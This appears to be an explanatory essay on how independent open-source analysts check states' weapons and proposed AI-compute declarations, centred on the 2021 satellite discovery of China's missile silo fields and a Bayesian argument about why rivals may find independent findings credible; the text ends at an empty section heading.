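# Independent open-source analysts as checks on weapons and AI compute declarations

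## What a declaration is, and how outsiders came to check them

Open-source analysts are researchers outside government who study data that anyone can look up or buy, such as satellite images, customs records, tenders and company filings. In arms control, they use these data to find military and industrial sites that states have not disclosed. Their best-known success came in 2021, when several of them found fields of missile silos under construction in China. These discoveries matter most when a state has formally listed what it owns, because a site missing from the list is evidence that the list is false. Researchers have recently proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence under which states would list their data centers and chips. Open-source analysts might be able to find gaps in those lists too.

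### Accuracy and completeness

A declaration is a state's formal statement, under an agreement, of the weapons, materials, sites or chips it holds. The treaties by which Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear missiles depend on an exchange of declarations, which each side's inspectors then check at the other's bases. Ola Dahlman, a specialist in verifying the nuclear test ban, notes in *Arms control verification* (2010), a collection from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that the annexes to the 2010 New START treaty contain 174 pages of definitions and descriptions of declarations and inspections.

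A declaration can be inaccurate, when a listed site holds more or less than the state reported, or incomplete, when something that belongs on the list is missing. Dahlman considers accuracy fairly straightforward to verify and completeness far more difficult. To check accuracy, an inspector visits a listed site, counts what is there and compares the count with the declaration. Completeness is a claim about every place that is not on the list, so no number of visits to empty sheds can prove it, but a single omission disproves it. A few researchers with a modest budget for pictures can therefore matter, because they can show that a declaration is incomplete even though they can never certify that it is complete.

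The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs safeguards, the system of accounting and inspection for nuclear material, learned this lesson in Iraq. Inspectors used to have routine access only to agreed points inside the facilities that a state had declared. Iraq ran a clandestine weapons program for years, mostly outside that routine, so inspectors could have confirmed every figure it gave them and still missed the program. States then negotiated additional protocols, which let inspectors go anywhere on a nuclear site and to other places where nuclear material may be present. The IAEA (2013) says it has both the right and the obligation to verify that declarations are correct and complete. Even with wider access, however, the agency could not establish completeness alone. According to an article in the IAEA's Bulletin, the problem has no effective solution without a high level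 of cooperation from the state.

No treaty needs perfectly complete declarations. The negotiator Paul Nitze told the US Senate, when it was considering the 1987 Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, that verification was effective if it revealed any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. How hard it is to check that a declaration is complete therefore depends on how small a violation can be and still count as significant.

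*Redefining Societal Verification* (2014), by a working group of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organization, separates monitoring, the gathering of facts, from verification, the political judgment of whether a state has kept its obligations. Open-source analysts monitor, and they can challenge a declaration by giving governments evidence that it is false or incomplete. The accused state's response may be as informative as that evidence. Podvig observes in *Exploring Options for Missile Verification* (2022) that outright violations are exceedingly rare and that in most compliance disputes the strongest evidence has been a state's unwillingness to cooperate with the checks.

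### Declaring AI chips

No agreement yet obliges any state to declare its AI chips, the processors built for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Declarations of compute, or computing capacity for AI, have only been proposed. Governments negotiated about other AI issues in 2026. In September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, their presidents agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same month, ten states signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is a joint statement rather than an inventory. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration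 for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, describes its aim as combating the unauthorized transfer or misuse of technology.

Proposals differ widely in what they would have people declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would require the owners and users of large clusters, meaning thousands of AI chips, to report confidentially which clusters they own and what they run on them. A complete declaration would list every large cluster and all the large-scale work done on each. An analyst with satellite images could plausibly detect only a missing cluster, not undeclared work on a listed one. Baker and colleagues consider the list of clusters less sensitive than the reports of what they run, because it reveals no models or algorithms, and they note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

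A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets a far lower threshold. It would cover any set of chips with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a set of which cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to locate these clusters, inventory them and move them into declared facilities, and would have to give at least 14 days' notice of any later transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a standing version of this inventory, a registry of who owns each chip and where it is, which the parties would have to update with each sale.

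If a state declares 200,000 chips in twelve data centers, inspectors can visit all twelve and count them, but they can't learn from those visits whether another 20,000 chips are running in a thirteenth building. More than enough of the world's chips are unaccounted for to fill one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws on databases from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller firms, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A million chips of the H100's capacity would make nearly 60,000 clusters just over the draft treaty's limit, and a hundred of them fit, with their cooling, in a 12-meter container.

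*How to Catch a GPU* also indicates that if parties tracked every new chip from the factory onward, the search for hidden capacity would matter most at the first declaration, because only chips that existed before the agreement began could be hidden. Without such tracking, the search would have to continue indefinitely. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls undeclared facilities "dark compute" and treats detecting them as a critical challenge for any agreement that restricts frontier AI. Baker and colleagues expect modest help from outsiders in this search. They list satellite images and open sources as supplements, less robust than the main layers of their scheme, which include monitoring devices on the chips, whistleblowers and national intelligence services.

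### Why states keep their own evidence to themselves

States have long searched for each other's hidden sites without outside help. They use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and sensors for checking whether others keep an agreement. Imaging satellites are the most important, but states also use radar, seismic instruments, air and soil sampling and electronic surveillance. Podvig points out that these means operate whether or not a treaty mentions them, so even an agreement with no verification terms can be checked to some extent. Washington and Moscow also gave them legal protection in the START and INF treaties, in which each side agreed not to hide the relevant objects from the other's satellites. Under the INF Treaty, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of missile shelters so that satellites could photograph the inside.

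This works well between two states that both own such satellites and only need to convince themselves, but badly when one of them has to convince somebody else. A released picture shows an adversary how sharp the camera is and roughly what it can miss, which helps the adversary hide things better. Kubiak (2021), in *Harnessing transparency potential for missile non-proliferation*, gives the INF Treaty's last dispute as an example. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the treaty banned, and Washington took several years to share enough evidence to convince its NATO allies. The Dutch government then announced that it had independently confirmed the violation, without specifying its data or methods. As of 2021, the public had still seen no evidence.

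Kubiak concludes that the world needs more "shadow monitoring" outside government, whose evidence anyone can trace. But in her own example, a dispute over how far a cruise missile could fly, she records that none of the institutes and individuals known for watching missiles published evidence. A picture of a launcher from above does not show the missile's range. Open-source analysts can replace secret evidence only where the violation is visible, such as a building, a hole in the ground or a shipment.

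### What commercial imagery can show

Commercial imagery means satellite pictures that companies or civil space agencies sell or give away. Its usefulness for finding an undeclared site depends on ground resolution, the area a picture covers and the revisit rate. Improving one of these usually worsens another.

Ground resolution is the width of the patch of ground that one pixel records. The sharpest commercial satellites in 2021, the WorldView-3 type, had a resolution of 31 centimeters, according to Kubiak. At that resolution a family car is about fifteen pixels long and six wide, which is enough to tell it from a truck. The Argentinian company Satellogic offered images that recorded many bands of light at a resolution of 25 meters. In those images a car is smaller than one pixel, and a hall 100 meters long is four pixels long.

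Satellites with sharper cameras photograph smaller areas, because a square kilometer takes about ten million pixels at a resolution of 31 centimeters and 1,600 at 25 meters. Somebody therefore has to tell them where to point. The revisit rate is how often a satellite, or a company's whole fleet, returns to the same spot. In 2021, a WorldView-3 satellite passed over a given point about every two weeks, while the company Planet, with some 200 satellites, delivered coarser pictures daily. Fleets have grown since, but the trade-off between sharpness and coverage remains. Analysts work around it by using frequent, coarse pictures to spot changes and then buying a sharp picture of the place that changed.

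Ordinary optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky, while radar satellites also work at night and through cloud, and infrared sensors detect heat. They rarely show what happens under a roof or below ground, so an analyst has to infer a site's purpose from external features such as the fences, the curve of the access road and the cooling equipment.

The companies also control the supply of data. NTI rejected the phrase "public technical means" partly because most of the data are privately owned, and the owners can refuse access for any reason. Some governments make image providers blur particular sites or suspend sales, but these restrictions become less effective as more countries have their own providers. For some time Google and Bing blurred Volkel, a Dutch air base that houses American nuclear weapons, while the Russian service Yandex showed it clearly. Viewers could also use the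 blur to locate the sensitive site.

### What a reader has to trust

An official who reads a public finding about her own country or a rival has to trust that the data are authentic and that the analyst read them correctly and chose the target fairly. A finding that meets only two of these three conditions can still mislead.

Authenticity is the easiest to test. A hacker or a dishonest publisher could alter an image, and Kubiak reports that watermarks able to prevent this were not yet practical for satellite pictures in 2021. For images used publicly, the guarantee was mostly the license between the company that took the picture and the publisher. But anyone who doubts a picture of a large building can buy another from a different company, preferably one in a different country, because the building will still be there.

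It is harder to establish that an image has been interpreted correctly, partly because images are so persuasive. In *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, a report on a Princeton workshop, Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian (2023) remark that a picture still seems to offer irrefutable proof, while readers treat a text as an argument they can contest. NTI gives a hypothetical example of how people might work out what a picture shows. A blogger posts an image of a new facility and asks what it is, and image analysts, engineers and native speakers of the local language reply. Together they build a compelling but circumstantial case. Other specialists can repeat such an analysis if the analyst has published the coordinates, dates and reasoning. In 2014, NTI doubted that governments were ready for public interpretations that disagree with their own secret ones.

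Unfair choice of targets is a different kind of problem, because it can mislead even when every finding is true. A police force that stops only cars from one town can be right about every fine and still give a false picture of who speeds. Nobody can watch the whole Earth closely, so each investigation starts from a reason to look at one place, such as a government's accusation, a leak, a rumor, an odd shipment or curiosity. If those reasons come mostly from one side, newspapers will mostly report gaps in the other side's declarations. Al-Sayed and her co-authors, borrowing the phrase "selective gaze", think much current work has this problem because it follows the concerns of the United States and its allies. A second picture or a second analyst does not correct this bias. Readers would need to know where else the analyst had looked, and findings rarely include that.

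### From citizen inspectors to image analysts

The idea that citizens could check on states is almost as old as nuclear weapons. Leo Szilard, a Manhattan Project physicist, described it in a 1946 essay on whether an inspection system could avert an arms race. In the 1950s Seymour Melman and Lewis Bohn developed it as "inspection by the people", in which a disarmament treaty would call on citizens to report violations by their own governments and require those governments to promise not to punish them. The Cold War was a poor time for this idea because governments worried about spying. They were also secretly building aircraft and satellites, for their own use only, that seemed to make informants unnecessary.

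Independent expertise emerged in the 1980s out of alarm at the arms race. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began publishing the Nuclear Weapons Databooks, which compiled open-source information on American forces and warhead production. Later volumes covered the Soviet arsenal in 1989 and the British, French and Chinese arsenals in 1994. The series began before the public could buy satellite images, which Kubiak says became possible in 1986. A year later, the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs used such images to study Soviet military and nuclear facilities on the Kola Peninsula, the earliest use of commercial imagery for security analysis that she records.

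In 1992 Joseph Rotblat, another Manhattan Project physicist and a founder of the Pugwash conferences of scientists, revived the older idea under the name "societal verification". He defined it as a way of monitoring treaties without technology, "based on the involvement of the whole community, or broad groups of it". Iraq's undeclared program had just come to light, and Rotblat concluded that inspectors and satellites might never be enough to show that a state had given up its last weapons. He wanted treaties to give citizens the right and the duty to report their own state's violations. Insiders might notice odd recruitment or purchases, and people living near a plant might see the trucks or the pollution. A similar clause came up in the negotiation of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons but was not adopted.

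The analysis of satellite pictures spread in the 1990s. Early in the decade, firms in the United States and Russia began to sell images from their countries' spy satellites, and in 1995 the US government released old pictures from its Corona satellites. John Pike's Public Eye program at the Federation of American Scientists used both kinds of image to inform public debate about arsenals around the world. By the end of the decade, websites such as Microsoft's TerraServer had made overhead pictures available to the public. A 1999 Princeton study used the new sources to estimate the size of Russia's arsenal and the capacity of its warhead stores, as a guide to how far further reductions could go. After American and British claims about Iraqi weapons in the early 2000s proved unfounded, more researchers turned to open sources to test official accusations themselves.

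By 2020 the field consisted of university groups, research institutes and companies in a handful of mostly Western countries, which published their analyses online and through the press. Al-Sayed and colleagues recount how analysts had turned from disarmament by the nuclear powers to the suspected programs of other states as American and Russian arsenals shrank. Rotblat had wanted citizens to report on their own governments, but these analysts mostly reported on foreign ones.

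## How analysts found China's missile silo fields in 2021

Until 2021, people outside government knew of about 20 operational missile silos in China. These underground shafts hold and launch intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). US defense officials had warned for several years that China would at least double its stock of nuclear warheads within a decade, but, as Kristensen and Korda (2021) point out, they gave the public no supporting details. Then, within six weeks in the summer of 2021, researchers announced three silo fields under construction in the deserts of northern China. The fields now contain 320 silos.

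### The shelters at Jilantai

The first of these finds depended on an earlier discovery by Hans Kristensen, who directs the nuclear information project at the Federation of American Scientists. He matched features in a short Chinese state television video of a military exercise to satellite images, as his colleague Korda (2026) recounts in *Eyes in the Sky*, and found a missile training area near Jilantai, in Inner Mongolia. The area stretches for 140 kilometers, and sharp images of all of it were too expensive, so Kristensen looked for new structures in free, coarse images from Europe's Sentinel satellites, which photograph the area every five days. He then examined those structures in sharp images from the company Maxar. In February 2021, he reported in the Federation's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* that at least 16 silos were under construction there.

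The builders covered the silos during construction, using solid halls for the early ones and what looked like tents or inflatable bubbles for the newest eleven. Pictures taken just before a cover went up let analysts connect it with the silo underneath. At one site in August 2019, workers had dug a deep hole six meters wide inside a shallower one about 15 meters wide, and a month later a hall stood over it.

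The dome-shaped covers protected fresh concrete from freezing and hid the work from satellites, but they were much easier to see from space than a silo. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*, a typical dome has an area of about 4,125 square meters. At 3-meter resolution, it fills more than 450 pixels, while a silo lid six meters across is two pixels wide.

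Kristensen thought a couple of new silo clusters might follow elsewhere in China once the military had finished its trials at Jilantai. At the time, builders had already been working for 11 months on a far larger field near the city of Yumen, in Gansu province.

### The search that led to Yumen

Jeffrey Lewis, then a professor at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, and friends in Washington had heard rumors that China was building silos faster than the public knew. Lewis suggested that Decker Eveleth, an undergraduate at Reed College, take a look. Eveleth had already mapped China's missile brigades, first on his own and then as Lewis's summer intern. Lewis described the search in *Nuclear Silos in the Chinese Desert* (2021), an episode of the Arms Control Wonk podcast. Eveleth studied the shelters at Jilantai, then searched other parts of China for anything that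 matched. At one point he divided Inner Mongolia into a grid and searched it block by block, which Lewis called extremely tedious.

Lewis had obtained an account for Eveleth with Planet, whose daily images have a resolution of about 3 meters, sharp enough to recognize the domes. Clouds obscure some of the images, but every couple of weeks there are enough clear ones to make a usable image of the whole country. After weeks of searching, Eveleth found 119 matching sites near Yumen, a count he and Lewis soon corrected to 120. In *Chinese ICBM Silos*, Lewis and Eveleth (2021) put the area at about 700 square miles (1,800 square kilometers), with each site about 3 kilometers from its nearest neighbor.

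Analysts using only high-resolution images would almost certainly have missed the field. Each image covers about 30 square miles, according to Lewis and Eveleth. At that size, covering China once would take more than 120,000 images, and covering the field at Yumen would take at least 24. An analyst who ordered one image of a random place in China would have had roughly one chance in 5,000 of hitting the field. Even an image that did would have shown only five to ten shelters, without the grid that made them look like a missile field. Google Earth offers high-resolution images for free, but Lewis thought it might not have updated such a remote desert for another year or two.

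The coarse images showed a grid of domes but not much detail. Yumen also has a large wind farm, so Lewis and Eveleth looked for evidence that could distinguish a missile field from a civilian project. They found a military base near the center of the field and roads that seemed designed to make access difficult. Planet also took high-resolution pictures of selected places at their request. Some showed circular pits, like those at Jilantai, that the builders had not yet covered.

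The strongest evidence was a set of bunkers, built in pits and then covered with earth. Trenches, presumably for communications cables, ran from each bunker to ten silo sites. A military would connect a launch control center to its missiles this way, and twelve such centers would serve all 120 silos. None of these clues would have been enough alone, because wind farms also need trenches and roads, and sports clubs put inflatable domes over tennis courts. Eveleth argued in The National Interest's *Obstacle or Opportunity For U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Arms Control?* that no civilian project would need so much infrastructure in such a place.

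The *Washington Post* first reported the find on June 30, 2021. According to Cipriani's account for the Middlebury Institute, Lewis later said that he and Eveleth had thought there might be silos there, but far fewer.

### A mistake about the starting date

Lewis and Eveleth corrected an early mistake of their own. In their first conversations about Yumen, including the podcast, they said that construction had begun after February 2021. Most of the construction did come after that date, but when they examined older images more closely, they found work from March 2020 that they had overlooked. The Federation of American Scientists later noted that the first 11 shelters at Yumen, built between March and October 2020, were solid halls. Anyone scanning old images for inflatable domes could easily have missed them.

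The error affected a political question. Trump administration officials had warned about China's growing arsenal, and Lewis's co-host asked whether Yumen might explain their warnings. Lewis said he didn't know, because he believed all the construction had happened after Trump left office. It had begun ten months before that. Dates would matter even more under an agreement that banned new silos from a certain day, because an analyst who dated the first digging 11 months too late could mistake permitted construction for a violation.

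### Hami and Ordos

Matt Korda, Kristensen's colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, followed Eveleth's example and searched for more domes. On July 26, he and Kristensen announced a second field near Hami, in Xinjiang, about 380 kilometers northwest of Yumen. News reports gave it 110 silos, most of them not yet built. Domes stood over at least 14 silos, according to Yeni Safak's *US scientists claim China building 2nd missile silo field*, and Korda and Kristensen projected the rest from the layout of the site. They now count 110 silos there, matching their projection.

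On August 12, Roderick Lee of the China Aerospace Studies Institute publicized a third field, at Hanggin Banner near Ordos in Inner Mongolia. He identified at least 29 silos, 13 of them under domes, according to *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021). The domes were round, unlike the rectangular ones at Yumen and Hami. Lee used free Sentinel-2 images with 10-meter pixels, in which a dome is about eight pixels across.

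Lee's institute belongs to the US Air Force, so Ordos was not an independent find, even though anybody could repeat his work for free. Accounts of the discoveries often omit this. Korda (2026) credits non-governmental organizations with revealing all three fields in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, but he and Kristensen wrote in 2021 that a military research unit had disclosed Ordos. Researchers outside government found the other two fields, which contain 230 of the 320 silos.

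Analysts found sites sooner once they knew what to look for. Eveleth found Yumen about 15 months after work started there. The delay was about five months for Hami and three or four for Ordos. But knowing the pattern helps only with sites that share it, and Korda and Kristensen warned against confirmation bias in case China had other sites that nobody had spotted.

### How US officials endorsed the finds

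The White House and the Defense Department did not answer the *Post*'s questions about Yumen before it published the story, which the Anchorage Daily News carried as *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021). The next day, State Department spokesman Ned Price treated the find as credible, saying that these reports and other developments suggested China's arsenal would grow more quickly (South China Morning Post, *Reports that China is building new intercontinental ballistic missile silos 'concerning'*).

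US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, was more direct. After the announcement of the Hami field, it shared the *New York Times* report on Twitter and confirmed that it believed the sites were ICBM silos, not wind farms as some Chinese media had suggested. Its commander, Admiral Charles Richard, told a missile defense conference on August 12 that he usually had to pay people for such work, and advised anyone who enjoyed looking at satellite images of China to "keep looking". Lee published the Ordos field the same day. The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* describes these events and calls it curious that the Pentagon left the disclosures to outsiders when it could have released unclassified pictures itself.

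The endorsements carry some weight because Strategic Command could use secret sources and better satellites. But it also had an interest in confirming the silos, because they supported Richard's warnings to Congress and the Pentagon was defending an expensive program to replace its own missiles. The confirmation was also not fully independent of the discovery, since rumors in Washington had prompted the search at Yumen. Lewis did not say where the rumors started, but if they came from people with access to intelligence, officials were partly confirming their own information.

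Stronger evidence appeared when the builders began removing the shelters. By late 2021 they had taken down more than 40, at least 29 of them at Yumen. Korda and Kristensen saw what looked like a silo hatch on a raised mound underneath, along with small auxiliary buildings and an access road with wide turns for long trucks. The finished silos at Jilantai had the same features. Lewis and Eveleth had in effect predicted in June what lay under the shelters, and anyone who bought an image could now check the prediction.

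Korda and Kristensen still wrote of "suspected" and "apparent" silos. They also examined another site in China with structures in a similar pattern, but sharper images showed that these were parts of a wind farm.

### Full silos or a shell game

Lewis and Eveleth had the same images but disagreed about how many missiles China would put in the silos. Lewis leaned strongly toward a "shell game", in which China would move a small number of missiles among many silos so that an attacker could not know which silos to hit. Eveleth was neutral. The shell game idea came from an American plan of the late 1970s to hide 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters, or 23 shelters for each missile.

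Lewis based his case on the silos' layout and on China's past. China had placed its older silos far apart, but those at Yumen stood close together in a grid much like the one the United States had planned for its MX missile. In the 1980s, Chinese planners studied the American scheme and then built decoy silos, shallow holes disguised as real ones. Lewis also doubted that China had enough nuclear material for hundreds of additional warheads.

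Lewis worked through the arithmetic on a later podcast, Arms Control Wonk's *A Second Silo Field* (2021). He assumed that one American Minuteman warhead would have a 66 percent chance of destroying a silo, a figure that depends on the warhead's explosive power, its accuracy and the strength of the silo. A silo would then have a 34 percent chance of surviving one warhead and about a 12 percent chance (0.34 × 0.34) of surviving two. Lewis counted 246 silos across Yumen, Hami and Jilantai. If China hid 25 missiles among them, an attacker who fired two warheads at every silo would use 492 warheads, and about three missiles would survive. If each missile carried three warheads, China could strike back with eight or nine warheads.

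Kristensen and Korda doubted this explanation because one large field would have been enough for a shell game, and China was building several. Lewis thought a second field made the shell game more likely. His own model shows why the number of fields is not strong evidence for either view. If the number of missiles stays the same, adding empty silos does not help more missiles survive as long as the attacker has two warheads for each silo. It does increase the number of warheads the attacker needs. An attacker would need 240 for Yumen alone and 640 for all three fields, and the United States had only 400 Minuteman missiles in its silos. But full silos would require just as many warheads as empty ones, so China had a reason to build several fields whether or not it planned to fill them.

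Satellite images were unlikely to settle the question. Lewis and Eveleth agreed that analysts can hardly tell from above which missile canisters are full. Nicola Leveringhaus, a specialist in East Asian security, adds in RUSI's *De-constructing Talk on Missile Silo Construction in China* (2021) that even a picture of a missile going into a silo might show a dummy. Inspectors could count the missiles in a shell game without learning where each one was, and the United States drew up procedures for this when planning the MX. But Lewis noted that China would have to accept far more intrusive inspection than anyone had ever imagined.

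### What the silos hold now

In its 2024 report on China's military, the Pentagon said that China had loaded at least some of the new silos. In the next edition, released in December 2025, it said that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them with DF-31-class missiles. Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, puts this at about a third of the silos in the new fields.

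If the Pentagon is right, China has already gone well beyond the small force Lewis had in mind, which he calculated would fill about one silo in ten. Up to two-thirds of the silos may still be empty, but that could simply be because China is still building at all three fields. In a July 2026 table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and their colleagues assign 150 warheads to the silo-based missiles. They think those missiles will eventually carry about twice as many, enough for one warhead in almost every silo.

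The same analysts have not been able to confirm the loading. For *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) searched images from several companies and found no widespread loading at any of the fields. In April and May 2024, they had seen covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, but these were too low for loading a missile. They link the covers to repairs, because US intelligence had reported that some silo lids did not work properly. Korda suggests that the Pentagon may have relied on human sources or intercepted communications. The failure to see loading in satellite images is weak evidence that none took place, because loading is much briefer than the months a construction shelter stands and is therefore easier to miss.

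The 150 warheads also don't independently confirm the Pentagon's claim. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce its total of more than 600 Chinese warheads from the forces they can observe only if they assign as many as 160 to the new silos, so their estimate for the silos depends partly on the official total. They warn that government and private estimates can build on each other until they form an echo chamber.

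Lewis and Eveleth also appear to have been wrong about the missile. They expected the newer DF-41, and the Pentagon had written for years that China was considering silos for it. At a parade in September 2025, however, China displayed a canister labeled "DF-31BJ". The J probably stands for *jing*, the Chinese word for a well, which the military also uses for silos. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the DF-41 carries up to three warheads and the DF-31 types carry one. If all 320 silos were loaded with DF-31s, they would therefore hold 320 warheads, compared with up to 960 if they were loaded with DF-41s.

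The count of the silos themselves has held up much better than these guesses about their contents.

| Field | Construction began | First public count | Silos in 2026 | Area in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | March 2020 | 119 (June 2021) | 120 | 1,110 km² |
| Hami | February or March 2021 | 110, mostly projected (July 2021) | 110 | 1,030 km² |
| Ordos | April or May 2021 | at least 29 (August 2021) | 90 | 830 km² |

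The current figures come from Kristensen and colleagues. Their area for Yumen is well below the 1,800 square kilometers that Lewis and Eveleth gave, perhaps because the two teams drew the field's edge differently. China is also building 30 silos for its older DF-5 missiles in mountains farther south, which brings the total number of new silos to 350. At Yumen, workers have been digging tunnels since early 2025 beside what seems to be the field's headquarters. The tunnels could store warheads, though nobody outside China has shown that they will. *China is building launch pads near its nuclear missile silos* (Torode, Chen and Kawoosa, May 2026) reported further military construction around the fields, again based on satellite images.

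### A discovery without a declaration

China had made no declaration for these finds to contradict. It has never published the size of its arsenal or a list of its missile bases. The New START treaty limited only American and Russian forces. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China has joined as a recognized nuclear power, does not explicitly forbid such powers from enlarging their arsenals. Kristensen and Korda argued that the build-up contradicted the spirit of that treaty, whose parties promise to negotiate in good faith about ending the arms race, but they did not identify any limit that China had broken. China had long said that it kept its nuclear forces at the minimum its security required, but it had never defined that minimum, so the discovery of 320 new silos could not prove the statement false.

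Without a treaty, the analysts' task was easier in one respect, because they only had to show that the silos existed. Under a treaty, they would also have had to show that each site belonged on China's list. Most of the sites at Yumen were pits under domes in June 2021, so a government could have replied that a pit is not yet a launcher. Whether that was correct would have depended on the treaty's definitions. The lack of a treaty also meant that nobody had a right to inspect the sites or demand an explanation, and the Chinese government has neither confirmed nor denied that they are silos.

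If there had been a limit, the analysts would probably have met Nitze's standard of revealing a violation in time for a response. They found the fields in 2021, and the Bulletin's table dates the deployment of the silo-based missile to 2023.

The silo fields were also easier to find than a site that a state badly wants to hide. The silos stood in open desert, in a regular grid, under large domes like those analysts had already seen at a training area. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *I-See-BMs* argues that China must at least have expected other countries to detect them, partly because the Hami field is close to an internment camp that was already under international scrutiny. China was not evading a treaty limit, so it had less reason to hide the construction than a state cheating on a treaty would have. Such a state could also learn from Lewis and Eveleth's article which shelters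 to avoid.

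## The case that independent analysts are easier for a rival to believe

US Strategic Command endorsed the Chinese silo discoveries within weeks, but American officials had little reason to doubt American researchers. A government that distrusts the United States is harder to convince. Officials in Beijing might dismiss a CIA report about an undeclared site without reading it. Several writers on verification argue that these officials should take the same report more seriously if it comes from a university or a think tank.

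Convincing a rival matters more when it doesn't already know whether an accusation is true. The accused government usually knows whether it is cheating, but Beijing might have to judge an American claim that a friend of China has hidden a site, or an American researcher's claim that the United States has hidden one.

The physicists Stubbs and Drell wanted the public to collect and analyze treaty data alongside governments (*Public Domain Treaty Compliance Verification in the Digital Age*, 2013). They used the term "public technical means" only for work whose results are also public, which excludes intelligence services that study open sources but keep their conclusions secret. Kubiak links openness to trust most directly, calling for "publicly shareable, traceable and thus credible evidence".

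### Why published evidence is easier to check

An outsider can publish the images, their dates, the coordinates and each step of the reasoning, so a reader can look for a weak step. Officials often publish only a conclusion. In January 2021, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo and his colleague Marshall Billingslea wrote in *Newsweek* that China launched 100 to 200 ballistic missiles a year. Kubiak points out that no evidence supports the figure, so a Chinese reader could only accept or reject it.

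Publication also lets a doubter repeat the observation by buying a new image or, in China's case, by pointing one of its own satellites at the coordinates. Kubiak concedes that amateurs make mistakes, but anyone can then point those mistakes out. However, a new image can't show a convoy that left last week or a trench that has since been filled in. For those, a doubter needs archived images, and perhaps only one company photographed the site that day.

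Outsiders also have no secret source to protect. When a government withholds its evidence, a rival can't tell whether the evidence is sensitive or merely weak. In 2021, Milonopoulos and Lin-Greenberg suggested on the website Good Authority that Washington may have kept quiet about China's silos to protect its sources, and could safely confirm the silos once researchers had published. Korda reports that diplomats find outside estimates of nuclear arsenals useful because they can discuss the numbers with foreign counterparts without revealing anything secret. But his team produces many of those estimates, and two diplomats can use a number as a starting point without either of them believing it.

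Finally, the analyst is not a party to the dispute. An intelligence agency works for a government that may gain from an accusation, for example by winning support for new weapons. Stubbs and Drell expected members of the public to "confront and challenge" their own governments as well as foreign ones, and thought this independent check would keep official monitors honest. Gottemoeller (2011), who had recently negotiated the New START treaty for the United States, asked in *From the Manhattan Project to the Cloud* whether social networks could provide "independent confirmation of official conclusions" about nuclear tests. RUSI's *Disarmament and Non-proliferation Verification* adds that a second set of observers gives more chances to confirm or refute a finding.

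A government could get most of these benefits by itself. It could buy commercial images, publish them with coordinates and invite its rivals to check them. But it would still be a party to the dispute, so what independent analysts add depends on whether a rival believes they are independent.

### How much a report should change a rival's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why independence matters so much:

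posterior odds = prior odds × P(report if violating) / P(report if complying)

The prior odds are what the rival believed before the report, and the posterior odds are what it should believe afterward. The fraction compares how likely the source was to issue such a report if the state was violating the agreement with how likely it was to do so if the state was complying. The numbers in the following example are invented.

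Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state has hidden a site, or odds of 1 to 9. A hostile government then accuses the state. The rival puts the probability of this accusation at 0.9 if there is a hidden site and 0.6 if there isn't. Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives 1.5, so the odds rise to 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent. The accusation changes the rival's estimate only slightly because the rival thought the government would probably make it even if there were no hidden site.

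Now suppose the report comes from an analyst who would publish it with a probability of 0.7 if there were a hidden site and 0.05 if there were none. The fraction is 14, so the odds rise to 14 to 9 and the rival's belief rises to about 61 percent. This analyst misses more violations than the accuser does, but she is more persuasive because she rarely reports a hidden site when there is none.

The gain shrinks quickly if the rival suspects that somebody is steering the analyst. Suppose a steered analyst would behave exactly like the hostile accuser. If the rival sees a 10 percent chance that the analyst is being steered, the probability of a false report rises from 0.05 to 0.105, and the rival's belief reaches only 43 percent instead of 61 percent.

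That calculation assumes that a steered analyst can make false claims as freely as a government with secret evidence. She can't if she has to publish coordinates that anyone can photograph. She could still misread a real building, but she couldn't invent one. If this lowers a steered analyst's probability of a false report from 0.6 to 0.2, suspicion does less damage:

| Chance, in the rival's view, that the analyst is steered | Belief if she can invent evidence | Belief if others can check her evidence |
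|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 61% |
| 10% | 43% | 55% |
| 25% | 31% | 49% |
| 50% | 21% | 42% |
| 100% | 14% | 33% |

Even an analyst whom the rival considers a mouthpiece would move the rival's belief to 33 percent, more than twice as far as the accuser with secret evidence would. How realistic this is depends on the finding. A steered analyst would struggle to mislead anyone about whether a building exists, but could much more easily mislead them about what happens inside.

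The rival's starting belief also matters. If it sees only a 1 percent chance that its friend is cheating, a report from the fully trusted analyst would raise that to about 12 percent. That might justify asking the friend a question, but not accusing it.

### When analysts contradict their own governments

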